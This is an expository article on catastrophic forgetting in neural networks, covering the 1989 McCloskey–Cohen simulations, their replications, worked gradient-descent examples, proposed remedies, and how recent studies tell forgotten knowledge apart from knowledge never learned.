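# Catastrophic forgetting in neural networks, and how gaps between training exposures test whether it explains a performance drop

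## What a network stores, and what counts as forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the abrupt, large loss of earlier learning that later training causes in an artificial neural network. If a network learns to handle one set of things well and is then trained only on something else, its performance on the first set can collapse after a small amount of new training. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen documented the effect in 1989 and called it "catastrophic" because it was so much worse than forgetting in people. Older papers mostly use the term "catastrophic interference". Because of this forgetting, companies tend to retrain a whole network from scratch on all the data rather than update it on the new data alone, as van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) point out in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*.

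### Units, weights and loss

A neural network is made of many simple computing units. Each unit takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, and turns the results into a single number for other units to use. Training changes the weights, which store what the network has learned. The language model Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion parameters, which are the weights plus some added constants called biases (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). Its developers trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens. A token is a word or part of a word. The model reads a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next.

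The loss is a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. For a language model it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Training lowers the loss by gradient descent, which Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes as running in a two-pass cycle. In the forward pass the network processes a batch of examples and the system computes the loss. In the backward pass an algorithm called backpropagation works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. Every weight then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

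*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *L* is the loss and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. With a slope of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01, a weight of 0.80 becomes 0.78. A training step updates all the weights once in this way.

This procedure does not reserve a place for each fact. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 37 tokens of text per parameter, so it could not give each token its own weight even if the procedure worked that way. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy network to model factual memory as a set of pairs, each matching a key (the subject of a fact) with a value (the answer). The network stores all the pairs in the same two tables of weights. Every query passes through both tables, so a change that teaches the network one new pair also shifts its answers to the old ones, slightly or badly.

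### The order of training

Sequential training means training on one set of items and then on another, without returning to the first. Interleaved training mixes the two sets. As van de Ven and colleagues stress, a network that forgets the first task under sequential training can learn both tasks when they are interleaved. The forgetting therefore results from the order of training, not from a lack of capacity.

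Language models go through both interleaved and sequential training. In pretraining, the long first phase, the model predicts enormous amounts of general text one token at a time, and its weights are adjusted to reduce its errors. Developers normally shuffle this text, so pretraining is roughly interleaved. Fine-tuning is a shorter phase that follows, using selected examples such as instructions paired with good responses. It can change all of the model's parameters or only some of them, according to Google. The pretraining text mostly does not reappear during fine-tuning, so moving from one phase to the other is sequential training and an obvious place to look for forgetting.

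A model can also learn a new task from examples in its prompt, but Jurafsky and Martin note that this changes no weights, and what the model learned is lost when the conversation ends. This loss doesn't count as forgetting here, because the weights never held the material.

To see whether a model has lost something during training, researchers need an earlier checkpoint or at least a record of earlier scores. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at a particular step. With checkpoints from steps 10,000 and 50,000, for example, researchers can ask both the same questions and compare the answers.

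### Stability and plasticity

Any system that keeps learning must change to take in new things but resist change to keep old ones. Carpenter and Grossberg (1986) described this "stability-plasticity dilemma" for pattern-recognition networks in *Adaptive Resonance Theory*, three years before McCloskey and Cohen's paper. Such a network must learn about significant new events but stay stable when irrelevant or often-repeated ones arrive. Their design used two subsystems. One refines the network's existing categories, and the other resets the first when something unfamiliar appears, so that the unfamiliar input gets its own category instead of changing an existing one.

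Catastrophic forgetting results from too much plasticity. Too much stability causes the opposite problem, which *The stability-plasticity dilemma* (Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin, 2013) discusses as entrenchment, where early items become so fixed in the weights that the network cannot learn later ones properly. The paper cites simulations by Andrew Ellis and Matthew Lambon Ralph in which the items introduced first produced fewer errors at the end of training than items introduced late, even when total frequency was equal.

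The advantage of items learned early may come from how the units compute their outputs. Many older networks used an S-shaped curve for this, and the size of a weight change depended on the curve's slope. The slope is 0.25 when the output is 0.5, but only about 0.01 when the output reaches 0.99. The weights into a unit stuck near 0 or 1 therefore barely change, however large its error. Mermillod and colleagues found that adding a constant of 0.1 to the slope removed the early-item advantage in their network, and that setting the constant back to zero restored it. Ellis and Lambon Ralph had still seen the advantage after a similar adjustment, perhaps because their training set was a different size, so the explanation is not settled. Whatever the cause, coming early in training can help or hurt an item, and the order of training alone is not enough to predict which.

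Researchers measure the trade-off between stability and plasticity in several ways. *Comparison of Input-Data Matrix Representations Used for Continual Learning* measures forgetting on a task as the model's best earlier score on it minus its current score. Stability is one minus the average forgetting across earlier tasks, and plasticity is the score on a new task divided by the number of passes through the data the model needed to reach it. A model that falls from 0.90 to 0.60 has a forgetting score of 0.30, while a model that has stayed at 0.60 throughout has a forgetting score of zero, even though the two now perform equally badly.

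### Exposures and the gaps between them

An exposure occurs each time an item appears in the training data and changes the weights. The item might be a fact, a word, a labelled picture or a rare spelling. The item's frequency is its share of the training data, and its exposure gap is the number of training steps between two exposures.

Under random mixing, the average gap between exposures to an item is one divided by the item's frequency per step. That frequency depends on both the item's share of the data and the batch size. If an item makes up one millionth of the data and each step processes 1,000 items, it appears about 0.001 times per step, so its average gap is about 1,000 steps. Random mixing spaces exposures irregularly, and for this item about 37% of gaps are longer than 1,000 steps and about 5% are longer than 3,000.

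An item that appears on average once every 1,000 steps gets about 1,000 exposures over a million steps. An item ten times as frequent gets about 10,000, with an average gap of 100 steps. Under random mixing, rare items therefore have both fewer exposures and longer gaps between them. The longer gaps are the reason to suspect that forgetting hurts rare items most.

### What people mean by a performance drop

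People say that a model "got worse" or "does badly" in situations that have little in common.

The clearest case of forgetting is a single model whose score falls as training continues. The weights at step 50,000 come from updating the weights at step 10,000, so if the later checkpoint fails a question that the earlier one reliably answered, something between those steps caused the failure.

When a new version of a product does worse than the version it replaced, the cause is harder to identify. If the developers trained the old weights further, the new version may well have forgotten something. If they started again from random weights, it cannot have forgotten what the old version could do, because its weights never held that ability. The drop would then probably come from different training data or a different method. Users seldom know whether the developers reused the old weights, and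 the drop looks the same to them in both cases.

A model that does worse on rare items than on frequent ones has not necessarily forgotten the rare ones. If it correctly answers 90% of questions about famous people and 50% of questions about obscure ones, it may have learned the obscure facts and lost them, or it may never have learned them. Forgetting requires that the model could once handle the item, and a single round of testing cannot show that it could.

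### Forgotten, never learned, or not expressed

Even when there is an earlier measurement to compare against, a network may give a wrong answer because it learned the item and lost it, because it never learned it, or because it still stores the item in its weights but doesn't produce it when asked.

In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) counted a "forgetting event" whenever a network misclassified a training picture it had previously classified correctly. This definition separates forgetting a picture from never having learned it. Checking every picture after every training step would have taken too much computation, so they checked each one only when it came up again in a batch, which makes their counts a lower bound. The networks trained on a single task, with no switch from old data to new. On MNIST, a set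 of handwritten digits, 91.7% of the training pictures had no forgetting events after the network first learned them, in any of five runs. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs, the figure was 31.3%. As a control, the team replaced the real weight changes with shuffled ones, which caused at most two forgetting events per picture and usually none. Networks therefore forget individual items even while old and new material is mixed, and they do so more than random weight changes would explain.

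When Toneva and colleagues ranked pictures from least to most forgotten, they placed those the network had never learned at the most-forgotten end, as if it had forgotten them infinitely often. This was reasonable for their purpose, which was to find pictures that could safely be dropped from the training set. But it means that some of the pictures ranked as most forgotten were never learned, and so were not forgotten.

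*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models lack facts from Wikipedia or store them but fail to recall them. It counts a fact as encoded if a model can reproduce it when given the passage that originally led up to it, and as known if the model can also answer four differently worded questions about it, two of them asked in the reverse direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the 2,150 facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they could not recall 25–33%. Popular and obscure facts differed by a few percentage points in encoding and often by more than 25 in recall. Much of the weakness on obscure facts is therefore a failure to retrieve something stored in the weights. The test doesn't show whether this is also forgetting, because it covered only finished models, and nobody outside the developers can check whether an earlier checkpoint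 retrieved the same facts more easily.

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) did measure the model before it learned each fact. They taught a small open model, Qwen3-4B, twenty invented facts one after another, for instance that a made-up metal melts when cooled. When they taught each fact by repeating the same statement, the finished model answered only 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly, which is close to total forgetting by the usual standard. But they also tracked how probable the model found a plain statement of each fact, on a scale where 0 is the value before the model learned the fact and 1 is the value straight afterwards. In the 54 cases where the model failed every question about a fact, the median was still 0.69. The measure is generous, since part of the remaining probability could come from familiarity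 with the odd words in the statement and not from the fact itself. Even so, a model that had returned to its starting point would have scored about 0.

The timing of a test can mislead too. Palit and colleagues trained a model on two sets of invented biographies, then fine-tuned it on new people only. When the new people's answers resembled those in just one of the old sets, recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered as training continued, and then slowly declined. The model never saw that set again, so the recovery must have come from knowledge that survived the collapse. A researcher who tested at the lowest point would have concluded that the facts were gone. Palit and colleagues reserve "catastrophic" for the slow final loss and treat the sudden collapse as a temporary loss of access, which is nearly the reverse of the older usage.

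## The experiments that established catastrophic forgetting

In the 1980s many psychologists used neural networks, which they called connectionist models, as theories of how people learn. McCloskey and Cohen tested networks on tasks that people also do, compared their performance with people's, and doubted that networks that forgot so much could be good models of human memory.

### How people forget a list of words

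Their human benchmark was a 1959 experiment by the psychologists Barnes and Underwood. As McLaren recounts in *APECS* (1993), volunteers learned to pair eight nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", until they could give all eight adjectives correctly. They then learned new adjectives for the same syllables, so that "dax" now went with "keen". Once they scored above 90% on the new list, they could recall about half of the original adjectives. Control groups suggested that time alone did not explain the loss.

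Psychologists call this retroactive interference, meaning that later learning harms earlier learning. They label the design AB–AC, where A stands for the syllables, B for the original adjectives and C for the new ones. People lose the B adjectives gradually as they practise the C adjectives. In the comparison in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995), people still recall more than half of the B adjectives after they have stopped improving on the C adjectives.

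This benchmark covers word lists, and people may do worse on other tasks. Subjects in the experiments in *Catastrophic Interference in Human Motor Learning* (1995) learned movements instead of words. They also showed catastrophic interference under some conditions, but seemed immune to it under others.

### The ones and the twos

In their best-known simulation, McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network to add. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989) rebuilt the simulation and describe it in detail in *Is There "Catastropic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* The network had 28 input units, 50 hidden units (the units between input and output) and 24 output units. Each input unit connected to every hidden unit, and each hidden unit to every output unit, for a total of 2,600 connection weights.

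Twelve input units coded the first number in a problem, twelve coded the second, and the remaining four marked the operation (add, subtract, multiply or divide). Half of the output units gave the tens digit of the answer and half gave the ones digit. Three neighbouring units coded each digit, with units 1 to 3 coding 0, units 2 to 4 coding 1, and so on. Digits that differed by one therefore shared two units, those that differed by two shared one, and those further apart shared none. For 1 + 3, the network had to switch on the units for 0 in the tens half of the output and the units for 4 in the ones half.

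When McCloskey and Cohen drew problems at random from the whole set, the network learned all the sums and products of the digits 1 to 9.

They then trained it in sequence, starting with the 17 "ones" facts (1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9) until every output unit was within 0.1 of its target. This took about 35 epochs, or passes through the training set. Next, they trained it on the 17 "twos" facts (2 + 1 to 2 + 9 and 1 + 2 to 9 + 2). The network learned the twos easily, but its performance on the ones dropped sharply almost at once. According to Wikipedia's *Catastrophic interference*, performance dropped sharply in the first trials on the twos even for 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets.

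McCloskey and Cohen used two scoring criteria, and the size of the measured drop depends partly on which one is applied. Under "within 0.1", every output unit had to be within 0.1 of its target, which was 0.9 for units that should be on and 0.1 for units that should be off. Under "best match", the output only had to be closer to the correct answer than to any other possible answer. For example, if the three units for the digit 4 come out at 0.7 and all the others are exactly on target, the answer fails the within-0.1 test but passes the best-match test.

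Later accounts give different figures for the same simulation. Hetherington and Seidenberg cite accuracy falling from 100% to 57% after one pass through the twos and to 30% after two. Another account gives 20% within five passes, 1% after ten, and 0% by fifteen. These figures could all be points on one curve, and the replication suggests that most of them are.

### The replication

Hetherington and Seidenberg used the same network and settings as McCloskey and Cohen, but ran it five times instead of twice. Their only change to the problems was to remove the overlap between the sets, leaving 16 ones facts and 16 twos facts. They trained the network on each set for 40 epochs. While it learned the twos, they tested it on the ones at intervals, without letting it learn from the tests.

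By the best-match criterion, the network got all 16 ones facts right before training on the twos. It got an average of 8.6 right (54%) after one epoch of twos and 2.8 (18%) after five. These percentages are close to the 57% and 20% in the two accounts of the original, so the early part of the curve looks reliable, and it is probably a best-match curve.

The score of zero after fifteen passes is harder to explain. In the original design, 1 + 2 and 2 + 1 were both ones facts and twos facts, so a network that had learned the twos should have got at least those two right, or 12% of the 17 ones. Hetherington and Seidenberg's network needed no more than 15 epochs to answer every ones fact correctly by best match, and there is no obvious reason for the twos to take much longer. But the original network took about 35 epochs to meet the within-0.1 criterion, so the shared facts could easily still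 have been failing it at fifteen. The zero therefore probably comes from a stricter way of marking, or from a count that left out the shared facts. In a further set of runs, Hetherington and Seidenberg's network still had 12.5% of the ones right after 40 epochs of twos.

They also measured the error directly, by summing the squared differences between each output unit and its target. The average error on the ones problems rose from 0.038 to 0.734 in a single epoch and reached 1.41 after five. A network that cleanly answered 5 when the correct answer was 4 would have an error of 1.28, because two units would each be off by 0.8. So by the fifth epoch, the average error was about as large as that of a clean answer that was off by one. This is consistent with the network having started to treat 1 + 3 as 2 + 3, two problems whose inputs share six of their seven active units, but an average can't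 prove that this happened.

McCloskey and Cohen noted that new learning was already known to disturb old learning in these networks, though other researchers had tended to describe the effect as mild or easy to avoid. Their new finding was how much the networks forgot and how quickly. Critics who thought the whole problem had been overstated independently replicated both results.

### The word lists in a network

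McCloskey and Cohen modelled their other simulation on Barnes and Underwood's experiment, so unlike the arithmetic simulation, it could be compared with human data. One group of input units represented the A item, and another represented the "list context", a pattern that indicated whether the network should respond with the B item or the C item. They trained the network on the AB pairs and then on the AC pairs, testing it on the AB pairs during the AC training.

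According to McClelland and colleagues, the network lost virtually all of the AB pairs before its score on the AC pairs rose above 0%. People in the same design forget only some of the old list while learning the new one. The network also tended to produce answers from the new list when tested on the old one. In McLaren's illustration, it outputs "keen" when prompted for the original partner of "dax" after training on the new adjectives, and it shows no sign of ever having learned "regal".

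According to Wikipedia, McCloskey and Cohen tried several remedies. They changed the number of hidden units and the learning rate, trained the network on the AB list well past mastery, froze some connection weights, and used targets of 0 and 1 instead of 0.1 and 0.9. None of these reduced the interference enough. They also got much the same result whether they represented each item with a single unit or with a pattern spread over several units.

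A network could reach 100% on both the AB and AC lists when training alternated between them. McLaren found the same with only two pairs per list and a slightly modified form of backpropagation. That network learned both lists with alternating training, but failed on the original list after sequential training, even by the lenient best-match criterion.

McRae and Hetherington argued in 1993 that the comparison with people is unfair, because a volunteer has decades of experience and the network starts from random weights. They trained networks on English words or word pairs before giving them lists of consonant-vowel-consonant strings to learn in sequence, and according to Wikipedia this essentially eliminated the catastrophic interference. This seriously qualifies the 1989 result, at least for material that resembles what the network already knows. But most of the networks that psychologists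 were using as models at the time had no such prior training, so the finding does not show that they avoid the interference.

### Ratcliff and recognition memory

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, independently reached much the same conclusion using a different kind of test. In a recognition experiment, people study a list of items and later say whether each test item was on it, without having to recall a partner for the item.

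Ratcliff used encoder networks, which learn to reproduce their input as their output after passing it through a layer of hidden units. Such a network can do a recognition task if it reproduces studied items more accurately than unstudied ones, because a close match between input and output is then a sign that the item was studied. Ratcliff gave the networks items in sequence, as in the standard human experiments, and then tested what they had retained.

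The networks rapidly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. According to Wikipedia, even one learning trial with new material caused a significant loss of the old, and the output for an old item was often a blend of that item and the new one. This happened in both small and large networks, and adding hidden units did not help.

In the larger networks, training on items A and B together and then on C and D together caused less forgetting than training on one item at a time, although the loss was still large. Training on one item at a time is the harshest form of sequential training because the network never returns to an earlier item. McCloskey and Cohen's networks, by contrast, cycled through a whole list many times before the list changed.

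Ratcliff also found that, while people get better at telling studied items from new ones the more they study, the networks' ability to do this either fell with more learning or went up and down. A likely reason is that an encoder network can learn to copy patterns in general, including ones it hasn't studied, so an accurate copy no longer indicates that it has seen the item before. Ratcliff added output units to signal whether an item was old or new, but they came on for every input. Adding a context pattern didn't solve the problem either.

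This failure is separate from forgetting. A network could reproduce every studied item perfectly and still give no indication that it had studied them. A researcher who tested only the studied items would miss the problem.

### Do children learn in blocks?

McCloskey and Cohen trained their network on the ones and then the twos because they thought this was closer to how children learn. Children start with simple sums and don't meet every sum in random order from the first day. McCloskey and Cohen concluded that if connectionist networks are to model human learning, "this sort of disruption would appear to be a significant problem".

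Hetherington and Seidenberg agreed that mixing all the problems from the start is unrealistic, but they thought strict blocks were just as unrealistic. They pointed out that arithmetic primers usually order problems by the size of the answer, not by whether one of the numbers is a 1 or a 2, so successive sets overlap a lot. Practice sheets for multiplication tables also mix new problems with old ones. Children therefore keep getting reminders of earlier problems, which the network in the 1989 simulation did not. Hetherington and Seidenberg expected that a few reminders would help a lot, because the network relearned the problems involving 1 faster than it learned comparable new problems.

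To test this, they designed a schedule that introduced new problems while gradually phasing out old ones. Each set contained 13 problems that appeared in no other set. The table shows how many times the network went through each set in one epoch.

| Stage | Ones | Twos | Threes | Fours | Fives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | – | – | – |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | – | – |
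| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | – |
| 5 | – | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The first four stages lasted ten epochs each. Adding the twos raised the error on the ones a little, but it recovered within a few epochs. Adding the threes and then the fours caused similar rises, though the rise in stage 4 was noticeably smaller. In stage 5, training no longer included the ones, and the error on them slowly began to rise again. But 35 epochs after the last exposure, following 2,730 trials on other problems, the network still got 11.8 of the 13 ones facts right, or 91%. In the blocked version, five epochs of 16 trials had reduced its score to 2.8 out of 16.

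The difference is striking, but the new schedule changed more than the blocking. Each ones fact had 60 exposures over the first four stages, compared with 40 in the blocked simulation, so the extra practice could explain some of the improvement. It probably doesn't explain much, because McCloskey and Cohen found that overtraining didn't solve the problem in their word-list network.

A bigger concern is that only the fives were new in stage 5, and they made up a sixth of the trials, about 455 of the 2,730. The network had already learned the twos, threes and fours alongside the ones, so practising them again was unlikely to change its weights much. In the blocked simulation, everything that followed the ones was new. The result shows that a network can keep old facts for a long time once it has learned them together with most of what comes later, but not that it would have kept them through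 a long run of entirely new material.

The objection is also weak against the word-list simulation. Barnes and Underwood's volunteers learned their lists in strict blocks, just as the network did, but they still remembered about half of the original adjectives, a very different result from the network's.

Hetherington and Seidenberg made a similar concession about Ratcliff's work, which they called impressive. They accepted that recognition experiments present items in strict sequence, and that the failure of his models suggested that networks trained by backpropagation could not account for this kind of memory. But they considered the task unusual, because the items are simple, unrelated and shown too quickly for people to rehearse them much. They thought most human learning was different enough that the failure might not carry over, and they called for more realistic models of particular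 tasks to find out. They described their own results as a few points in a very large space of possible networks and training schedules.

The argument about children matters much less to someone who wants a working network than to someone who wants to use one as a theory of the mind. Fine-tuning a language model usually means training in blocks, whether or not any child learns that way. The problem has also outlasted the small networks of 1989. In their 2024 review, van de Ven and colleagues still cite McCloskey and Cohen's chapter when describing how deep networks forget, and write that such networks "almost completely lack" the human ability to keep learning.

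## Why learning something new damages something old

McCloskey, Cohen and Ratcliff showed that networks forget abruptly. This forgetting results from how gradient descent changes weights.

### One training step and two items

Suppose a network has learned an old item and then takes one training step on a new one. Let *b* be the gradient of the new item's loss, meaning the list of slopes with one entry for every weight, and let *a* be the same kind of list for the old item. The step changes the weights by −η*b*. If the step is small, the old item's loss *L* changes by approximately

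Δ*L* ≈ −η (*a* · *b*)

Here *a* · *b* is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. If it is negative, the step that teaches the new item changes the shared weights in ways that raise the old item's loss. If it is positive, the step also lowers the old item's loss, which is a form of generalization. Kortge (1990), in *Episodic Memory in Connectionist Networks*, described interference and generalization as two forms of the same effect, in which learning one pattern affects the output for another.

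The first training step on something new does a little harm to a perfectly learned item, because the item's loss rises with the square of the distance that its output drifts. The formula predicts no harm from this step, because the item starts at the minimum of its loss, where every slope is zero. Once the output has drifted, the slopes are no longer zero and the formula starts to apply.

### A worked example

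One example is a network with three inputs, three weights and one output. The output is the sum of each input times its weight. The loss is half the squared error, and all the weights start at zero.

The old item has input (1, 1, 0) and target 1. Gradient descent raises the first two weights equally and stops at (0.5, 0.5, 0), where the output is 1.

The new item has the input (0, 1, 1) and the target −1. The network currently outputs 0.5 for it, so the error is −1.5. Gradient descent splits the correction equally between the second and third weights, which each fall by 0.75. The weights are now (0.5, −0.25, −0.75), and the new item's output matches its target of −1. But learning the new item has reduced the old item's output from 1 to 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.

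With a learning rate of 0.1, the correction takes many small steps. The first step lowers the old output from 1 to 0.85 and raises the old loss by only 0.011. At the second step, the old gradient is (−0.15, −0.15, 0) and the new one is (0, 1.2, 1.2). Their dot product is −0.18, so the formula predicts a rise of 0.018. The actual rise is 0.025, because the formula is exact only for infinitely small steps.

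The network could have stored both items. The weights (1, 0, −1) give 1 for the old input and −1 for the new one, and interleaved training would reach them.

The example also shows what determines the damage. Let *s* be the overlap between two inputs of equal length, from 0 (nothing shared) to 1 (identical), and let *t* be the new target. After learning the old item, the network already outputs *s* for the new one, so its error is *t* − *s*. Correcting that error fully moves the old output by

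*s* × (*t* − *s*)

In the example *s* is 0.5 and *t* is −1, which gives −0.75. If the inputs had nothing in common, the old output would not change. If the new target were 0.5, the network would have nothing to correct. Conflicting targets do harm by making the new error larger. French similarly reported in *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, a summary of a workshop on the subject, that forgetting is worst when high overlap in the hidden layer combines with a large output error.

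More overlap does not always cause more damage. If both items have the target 1, the old output moves by *s*(1 − *s*), which is largest when *s* is 0.5. The change is small for very similar items because the new one needs almost no correction, and for very different items because they share almost no weights. Larger networks show the same pattern. *Maslow's Hammer Hypothesis for Catastrophic Forgetting* starts from earlier findings that networks forget most when two tasks are moderately similar, and explains them by a trade-off between reusing hidden units and activating new ones. On this account, a network learning a moderately similar task adapts the units it already uses, when activating new ones would have worked better.

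The example also explains why overtraining didn't reduce forgetting in McCloskey and Cohen's experiments. Once the old output reaches 1, the error is zero and further practice doesn't change the weights. French (1991) made the point more generally in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, stating that a network trained 1,000 times on an association forgets it as quickly as one trained 100 times.

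### Overlap in the hidden layer

The same arithmetic applies to weights from hidden units to output units. Each weight changes in proportion to its hidden unit's activation, so two items interfere if they activate the same hidden units. French argued that this overlap directly causes catastrophic forgetting.

He measured overlap by taking the smaller of the two items' activations for each hidden unit and averaging these values over the layer. For the activations (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2), the overlap is (0.2 + 0.0 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.3. A look-up table stores each item in its own place, so its overlap is zero. Adding a new entry never erases an old one, but the table can't generalize.

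Murre (1992), in *The Effects of Pattern Presentation on Interference in Backpropagation Networks*, traced nearly all the interference in Ratcliff's first series of simulations to hidden-layer overlap. Backpropagation gives items in the same block distinct hidden patterns because the network is trained to distinguish them. Training doesn't separate the patterns of items in different blocks, and the relation between those patterns is almost random. Roughly half of the hidden units are active for any item, so in a layer of 50 units two unrelated items will share about 12. According to Murre, as few as two shared active units can erase the earlier item almost completely. Items share more units in a larger layer, which may be why extra hidden units didn't help Ratcliff. Murre also found no benefit in increasing the number of hidden units from 5 to 20.

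Kortge, however, found that larger networks forgot less when the patterns were unrelated. The difference may come from the coding, since Kortge's units ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, while most networks of the time used 0 to 1. Two random patterns of zeros and ones tend to share some active units, but with positive and negative values the agreements and disagreements cancel out on average. At French's workshop, the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky reported that recoding inputs from 0 and 1 to −1 and 1 reduced interference significantly.

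### Sharpening the hidden patterns

French tested his explanation with a method called activation sharpening, which reduces overlap. After each forward pass, the algorithm slightly raises the activations of the few most active hidden units and lowers all the others. It then treats the difference between the old and sharpened activations as an error and adjusts the weights from the input layer to reduce it, before ordinary training continues. Over time, each item relies on a few strongly active units, and weights attached to nearly inactive units barely change when a new item arrives.

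He trained a network with eight input, eight hidden and eight output units on eleven associations, taught it one more, and then tested one of the original eleven. The network did very badly on it at first, so he counted how many training cycles it took to relearn the association, averaged over twenty runs:

| Units sharpened | Cycles to relearn |
|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary backpropagation) | 330 |
| 1 | 81 |
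| 2 | 53 |
| 3 | 175 |
| 4 | 326 |
| 5 | 346 |

Sharpening two units gave the best result, which fits a rule of thumb French suggested for choosing how many to sharpen. With eight units, activating one allows only eight distinct patterns, too few for eleven associations, while activating two allows 28. With more than two active, the patterns start to overlap again. But the table measures how quickly the network recovered, not how much it could still answer unaided.

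French later reported that sharpening was ineffective for large data sets, because a few active units can form only a limited number of patterns. Murre warned that training with sharpening may never converge, because items within the same list can end up with overlapping patterns.

French also expected sharpening to weaken generalization, because it pushes the input through a bottleneck, but he did not measure this. Lewandowsky measured it and reported that sharpening reduced interference without weakening generalization, whereas methods that gave each hidden unit its own fixed, separate region of the input did weaken it. Whether generalization weakens therefore seems to depend on how a method removes the overlap.

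### Changing the learning rule

Kortge attributed forgetting to the learning rule rather than the hidden layer. Gradient descent changes the weights in the direction that reduces the new item's loss fastest, but half of all possible directions also reduce that loss, only more slowly. A different rule could use one of these that does less harm to old items.

In the worked example, removing the part of the new input (0, 1, 1) that overlaps with the old input (1, 1, 0) leaves such a direction, (−0.5, 0.5, 1). Changing the weights along this direction until the new item is correct gives (1, 0, −1), which answers both items correctly. The weights move farther this way, a total distance of 1.22 compared with 1.06 for gradient descent.

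A real network has no list of its old inputs to subtract, so Kortge used its errors to estimate which parts of an input were new. His networks were encoders, like Ratcliff's, and if an encoder copies part of a pattern badly, that part is probably unfamiliar. Kortge subtracted the output from the input to get a "novelty vector" and used this in place of the real activations when calculating weight changes. He used a similar vector for the hidden layer. Familiar parts of the input then had little effect on the weights.

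He trained networks on 15 patterns, one at a time, and tested how well they could copy each one. Ordinary backpropagation forgot less than Ratcliff's version had, partly because of the coding and partly because of larger starting weights, and the novelty rule forgot less still. A harder test used patterns that were all distorted copies of one prototype and therefore overlapped heavily. Backpropagation forgot a lot on this test, even in a network four times as large, while the novelty rule showed very little interference.

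This is good evidence that gradient descent is part of the problem, since the architecture stayed the same. The novelty rule has limited use, though. It learns each pattern more slowly than backpropagation, and it seemed to store information less well in small networks trained heavily on each pattern. As Kortge defined it, the rule also requires the output to have the same form as the input, so it doesn't apply to McCloskey and Cohen's arithmetic, where the network turns "1 + 3" into "4".

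### Units that respond only nearby

Another way to limit overlap is to build it out of the network from the start. The model in Kruschke, in *ALCOVE*, was designed to imitate how people learn categories. It represents each input as a point in a space whose dimensions are features such as size or brightness, and it places one hidden unit at the position of every training example. In the version Kruschke used, a unit's activation falls exponentially with distance:

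activation = exp(−*c* × distance)

The constant *c* sets how narrowly the unit responds, and the model learns how much each dimension counts toward the distance. With *c* = 1, a unit's activation is 1 for its own example, 0.14 for an input two steps away and 0.007 for an input five steps away. Training on the input five steps away therefore changes the unit's outgoing weight by less than 1% as much as training on its own example.

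In *Human Category Learning*, Kruschke (1993) compared ALCOVE with standard backpropagation on new data from human learners. The standard network catastrophically forgot earlier associations when it trained on new examples, but ALCOVE did not.

ALCOVE's protection against interference depends on the distance between items, so it is weakest when a new input lies close to an old one and needs a different answer. French pointed out that widening the range of inputs each unit responds to improves generalization but brings interference back. ALCOVE also needs inputs that fit sensibly into a space with a few dimensions. Kruschke doubted that verbs fit into such a space, which makes the design a poor candidate for modeling language.

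Rueckl (1993), in *Jumpnet*, tried to keep the benefits of overlap by adding a control network to an ordinary one. The control network, which has 48 units with only eight active for any input, temporarily adjusts the ordinary network's weights to suit that input. In a version of McCloskey and Cohen's word-list task, the combined network forgot only moderately. When it learned to copy patterns, its error on new ones was 0.043, not much worse than the ordinary network's 0.036. Giving the control network more influence further reduced interference but worsened generalization.

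### What the network already knows

The remaining explanation is that the networks started from random weights. In 1993, McRae and Hetherington found that prior training on English words virtually eliminated interference, which supports this explanation. At French's workshop, Hetherington explained that a network with relevant knowledge encodes new items in hidden patterns that overlap less than they would in an untrained network. Prior training probably also helps when new items follow regularities the network has already learned, because its initial errors are smaller and its weights need to change less.

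Large modern networks also forget, but pretraining and scale reduce the effect. *Effect of scale on catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2022) found that large pretrained image and language networks forgot much less than networks trained from scratch, and that forgetting decreased as model size and the amount of pretraining data increased. The small networks of 1989 are therefore a poor guide to how much a large model will forget, even though the same arithmetic applies to both.

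Prior training can help only with material that shares some structure with the earlier training data. A network can't learn from ordinary English which adjective an experimenter has paired with "dax", although training on English may help it represent the two words separately.

### Cliffs, and remembering too much

All possible settings of a network's weights can be pictured as a landscape, where the height at each point is the loss on the old items. Training on new items moves the network across this landscape. Some researchers call the steepest parts "weight cliffs", where a small move undoes much of the earlier learning.

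The usual evidence for a rugged landscape is a 1990 study by Kolen and Pollack. They trained a tiny network on a simple logical problem from 40,000 combinations of two starting weights, and found that very small differences in the starting point could greatly change how long training took. This is only indirect evidence of cliffs, because the study measured training time rather than the loss on old items. Forgetting can also happen without cliffs, as in the worked example, where the landscape is a smooth valley and the old output still falls by three quarters. Rueckl noted that taking smaller steps reduces the damage but slows the learning of new items.

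Removing interference can cause the opposite failure. Sharkey and Sharkey's *An Analysis of Catastrophic Interference* (1995) found, through formal analysis and simulations, that sequential training need not cause interference if the items follow a rule the network can learn and the network has seen a representative sample or enough successive sets. The network then treats new items correctly because it has learned the rule, but it can no longer tell the items it has studied from the ones it hasn't. They called this failure catastrophic remembering.

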